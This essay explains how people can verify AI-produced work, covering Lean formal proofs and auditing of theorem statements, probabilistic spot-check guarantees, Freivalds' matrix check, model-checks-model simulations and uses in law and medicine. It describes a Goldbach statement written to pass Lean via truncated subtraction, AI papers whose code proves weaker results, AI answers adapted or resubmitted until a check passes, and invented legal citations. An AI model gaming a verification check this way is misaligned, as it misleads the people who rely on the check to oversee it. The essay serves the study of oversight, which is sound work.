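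Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misleading version replaces p + q = n with p + q − n = 0. These normally mean the same thing, but when Lean subtracts natural numbers it never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the equation for 20 and every other even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, correctly, because the statement as written is true. Anyone can see that 3 + 3 is not 20, but only someone who knows how Lean subtracts would see that the theorem allows it.

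### How people audit the statement

The usual defence is to keep the statement separate from the proof. According to Reservoir, Lean's package site, a tool called Comparator takes one file that states the theorem, written by someone trustworthy, and another that contains the AI's proof. It checks that the proof establishes exactly the stated theorem, using only the axioms listed in a separate settings file. Without such a list, an AI could assume something close to the conclusion. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) suggested that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

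Lean's guide recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including all AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. With Comparator, someone still has to read the statement being proved, but not the proof itself.

*What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) quotes the four-line statement that Anthropic's code proves, which includes the condition that a, b and c are above zero. Someone with no more than school mathematics could probably check the statement quickly after learning a few symbols, although the proof has 13 million lines.

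Other statements depend on a long chain of definitions. According to the Xena blog, the statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The statement proved in an AI-written classification of the finite simple groups, a family of algebraic structures, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the hardest definitions.

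Sometimes a paper's formal theorem openly differs from its main result. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by its models. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did. In one case, the paper claimed to prove a conjecture from 1960, while the code proved one of its corollaries. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have missed the difference.

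Researchers are trying to automate parts of this audit. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses a test for problems with a single answer. If Lean accepts a proof that the answer is 12 and another that it is 15, the formal statement mistranslates the problem. In one collection of AI-translated problems, the researchers' AI provers proved at least one answer for 46% of the statements and two different answers for 5.4%. Nearly one in eight of the statements with a proof was therefore provably wrong. The test can't detect a bad translation that allows only one answer.

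Asking an AI to compare the two versions is less reliable. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined ten pairs of formal statements in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one statement and rejected the other. Lean showed that the statements were equivalent in nine of the pairs. In one pair the texts were identical, yet GPT-5.2 had scored them 10 and 2. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses AI for a narrower task. Its tool finds a short list of Lean statements that might match a claim in a paper, and a model labels how each one relates to the claim, so that a mathematician can review the result.

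Even if a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a checked proof of it doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. An AI may repair or replace a faulty step when translating an argument into Lean. Such a difference matters to readers who want to learn from the paper or build on its method, though not to those who only want to know whether the theorem is true.

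The plain-language summary can be wrong too. After the Aaronson-Ambainis proof came out, a computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem ruled out only one kind of quantum speedup, which few people had expected to exist, and had no effect on the best-known quantum algorithms. A layperson could not have settled this disagreement by running Lean on the proof.

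In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That is true for most people, who have to trust Lean's developers and whoever checked the statement. But they no longer have to trust the author of the proof or find an expert with 100 hours to check it.

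### Spot checks with a known chance of catching errors

Most everyday claims have no formal proof, but people may still be able to check parts of them. Zhang and colleagues asked when a claim has passed enough of these checks to justify accepting all of it.

In the main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and says it has no conflicts. The organiser lists the requirements: each session must suit its speakers and room, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. Ten sessions give 100 requirements. The organiser picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each random pick has at least a one in 100 chance of finding it, whatever the AI says. Asking the AI to explain the schedule may be useful, but the explanation does not count as evidence, because nobody knows how likely this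 is to expose a false claim.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does so. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/r after every pass. One failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. The soundness result is

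P(accept, if the claim is false) ≤ δ.

A false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20, even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the person has asked. The reasoning is like that for a gambler in a fair game who starts with £1 and can't go into debt. The gambler's money doesn't rise on average from one bet to the next, so the chance of ever having £20 is at most one in 20. When the claim is false, the score doesn't rise on average from one check to the next either.

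The completeness result concerns true claims. Let a be the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer to a check. If K passes are enough to reach the threshold, and the person has time for that many,

P(accept, if the claim is true) ≥ (ac)ᴷ.

Extra checks therefore make it harder for false claims to get through, but also give true ones more chances to fail.

With δ at 5%, an organiser who does nine checks in ten correctly needs 332 passes in a row. If every slip made a check fail, even a perfect schedule would have almost no chance of passing them all. If the same organiser spent four fifths of the rounds following up hunches, they would need 1,663 passes, because only the random checks carry a guarantee. Going through all 100 requirements once would be much quicker, since random checks save work only when each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim.

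### Freivalds' check

In 1977, Rusins Freivalds published such a check for the multiplication of two tables of numbers, called *matrices*. For example, a bakery that supplies two shops might have one table showing the trays each shop has ordered and another showing the ingredients in each tray.

| | Scones | Buns |
|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | 1 tray | 2 trays |
| Shop 2 | 3 trays | 4 trays |

| | Flour | Sugar |
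|---|---|---|
| Tray of scones | 2 kg | 1 kg |
| Tray of buns | 3 kg | 1 kg |

Multiplying the tables gives the ingredients for each shop's order. An AI answers that shop 1 needs 8 kg of flour and 3 kg of sugar, and that shop 2 needs 18 kg of flour and 9 kg of sugar. Shop 2 should need 7 kg of sugar.

To test the answer, the baker tosses a coin for each ingredient and adds up the weights of only those that come up heads. Suppose both come up heads. A tray of scones then takes 3 kg of ingredients and a tray of buns 4 kg, so shop 2 needs 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25 kg. The AI's figures for shop 2 add up to 27 kg, so the answer fails the test.

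| Ingredients chosen | Shop 2, from the orders | Shop 2, from the AI's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 kg | 0 kg | Pass |
| Flour | 18 kg | 18 kg | Pass |
| Sugar | 7 kg | 9 kg | Fail |
| Both | 25 kg | 27 kg | Fail |

Each test catches a wrong product with a probability of at least 1/2, however large the tables are and however many figures are wrong. To see why, suppose the coin for a wrong figure's ingredient is tossed last. Including that ingredient changes the error in the row's total, so the error can't be zero both with and without it, and at least one side of the coin exposes the mistake. The AI must commit to its answer before the tosses, or it could invent figures that pass.

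A wrong product has at most a 1/32 (3.1%) chance of passing five tests done without mistakes. The figures below are for tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, and they assume that the person makes a mistake in 2% of tests and that those tests always give the wrong result.

| Tests | Most wrong products accepted | Right products accepted | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% | 30,000 |
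| 3 | 13% | 94% | 90,000 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% | 150,000 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% | 300,000 |

Multiplying the tables directly takes 100 × 100 × 100, or 1,000,000, multiplications. Each test multiplies a table by a single column three times, which takes 3 × 10,000, or 30,000, multiplications, so five tests take 150,000.

If an AI gives 100 products and 10 are wrong, running five tests on each would let through an average of at most about 0.3 wrong products and accept about 81 of the 90 right ones. The expert in the earlier invented example let through one wrong product and accepted 89 right ones. The person running the tests doesn't need to know how the AI got its answers or what the tables are for.

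The guarantee covers one review of one fixed answer. Suppose someone sends back every product that fails, and the AI keeps returning new wrong ones. After ten attempts, the chance that one of them has passed all five tests could be as high as 30%. Anyone who asks a chatbot to "try again" until the answer looks right runs the same risk.

A laptop multiplies two tables of this size in a fraction of a second, so most people wouldn't bother with the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues use smaller tables, with 20 rows and 20 columns, to argue that several easy checks can be more dependable than one hard one. They set limits of 5% for the risk of accepting a wrong product and 10% for the risk of rejecting a right one. Five random tests met both limits, but one direct multiplication had a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product. That figure depends on how mentally demanding they assumed direct multiplication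 to be. With half the assumed demand, direct multiplication also met both limits.

### What the simulations could test

No humans took part in the paper's simulations. One AI model answered multiple-choice questions and defended its answers, and a second model questioned the first before accepting or rejecting each answer. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first one's original answer.

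| Model answering, model checking | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam (harder, many subjects) | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 73% |

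On the science questions, the checking models were useful filters. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to generate questions about the steps that mattered. Laypeople who question a chatbot about law or medicine may have the same problem.

The simulations don't test the theorems either, because they didn't restrict the checking models' questions or keep an evidence score. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment to compare three ways people could check a claim: reviewing all of it at once, making small checks of evidence they already have, and making small checks of evidence they request from the AI. Until someone runs it, nobody knows how often people would carry out such checks correctly.

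### What medicine and law would need

This kind of guarantee requires that every false claim break at least one item on a complete list, and that the person be able to check any item against a reliable record. They also need to know roughly how often they make mistakes.

Parts of a legal argument meet these conditions. Suppose an AI writes a legal brief that cites 40 cases, 10 of which it made up. A client who looks up five at random has a 78% chance of finding at least one fake. If only one case is made up, the chance falls to 12.5%, but the client can still look up all 40. Passing this check is evidence only that the cases exist. Whether they support the argument is a matter of interpretation, and competent lawyers may disagree. Checking simple facts can't rule out a bad argument, because a bad argument can get all of them right.

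Patients can also check some medical advice themselves, for example by comparing a recommended dose with the leaflet in the box. But advice to stay at home can be dangerous even if every fact the chatbot states is accurate. In the Oxford trial, the person with bleeding around the brain who was told to lie down in a dark room had not mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Spot-checking the chatbot's statements would not have revealed this omission.

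Reviewing a sample of a system's answers, as planned for the Utah prescription pilot, measures only its average accuracy over many patients. A patient who knows that a chatbot is right 95% of the time still can't tell whether today's advice is wrong. The soundness result is stronger because it limits the chance of accepting any given false claim.

Doctors could turn some medical advice into a claim that patients can check. For a headache, they might list the warning signs that call for emergency care, including sudden onset and a stiff neck. A chatbot's advice to stay at home would then include the claim that none of these signs is present, and the patient could check each one. Patients may misjudge a sign, and the list may leave out a rare danger, so this check gives a much weaker guarantee than a mathematical proof. As with a formal theorem, an expert would have to check that the list contains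 the right signs, but could do so once for everyone who uses it.
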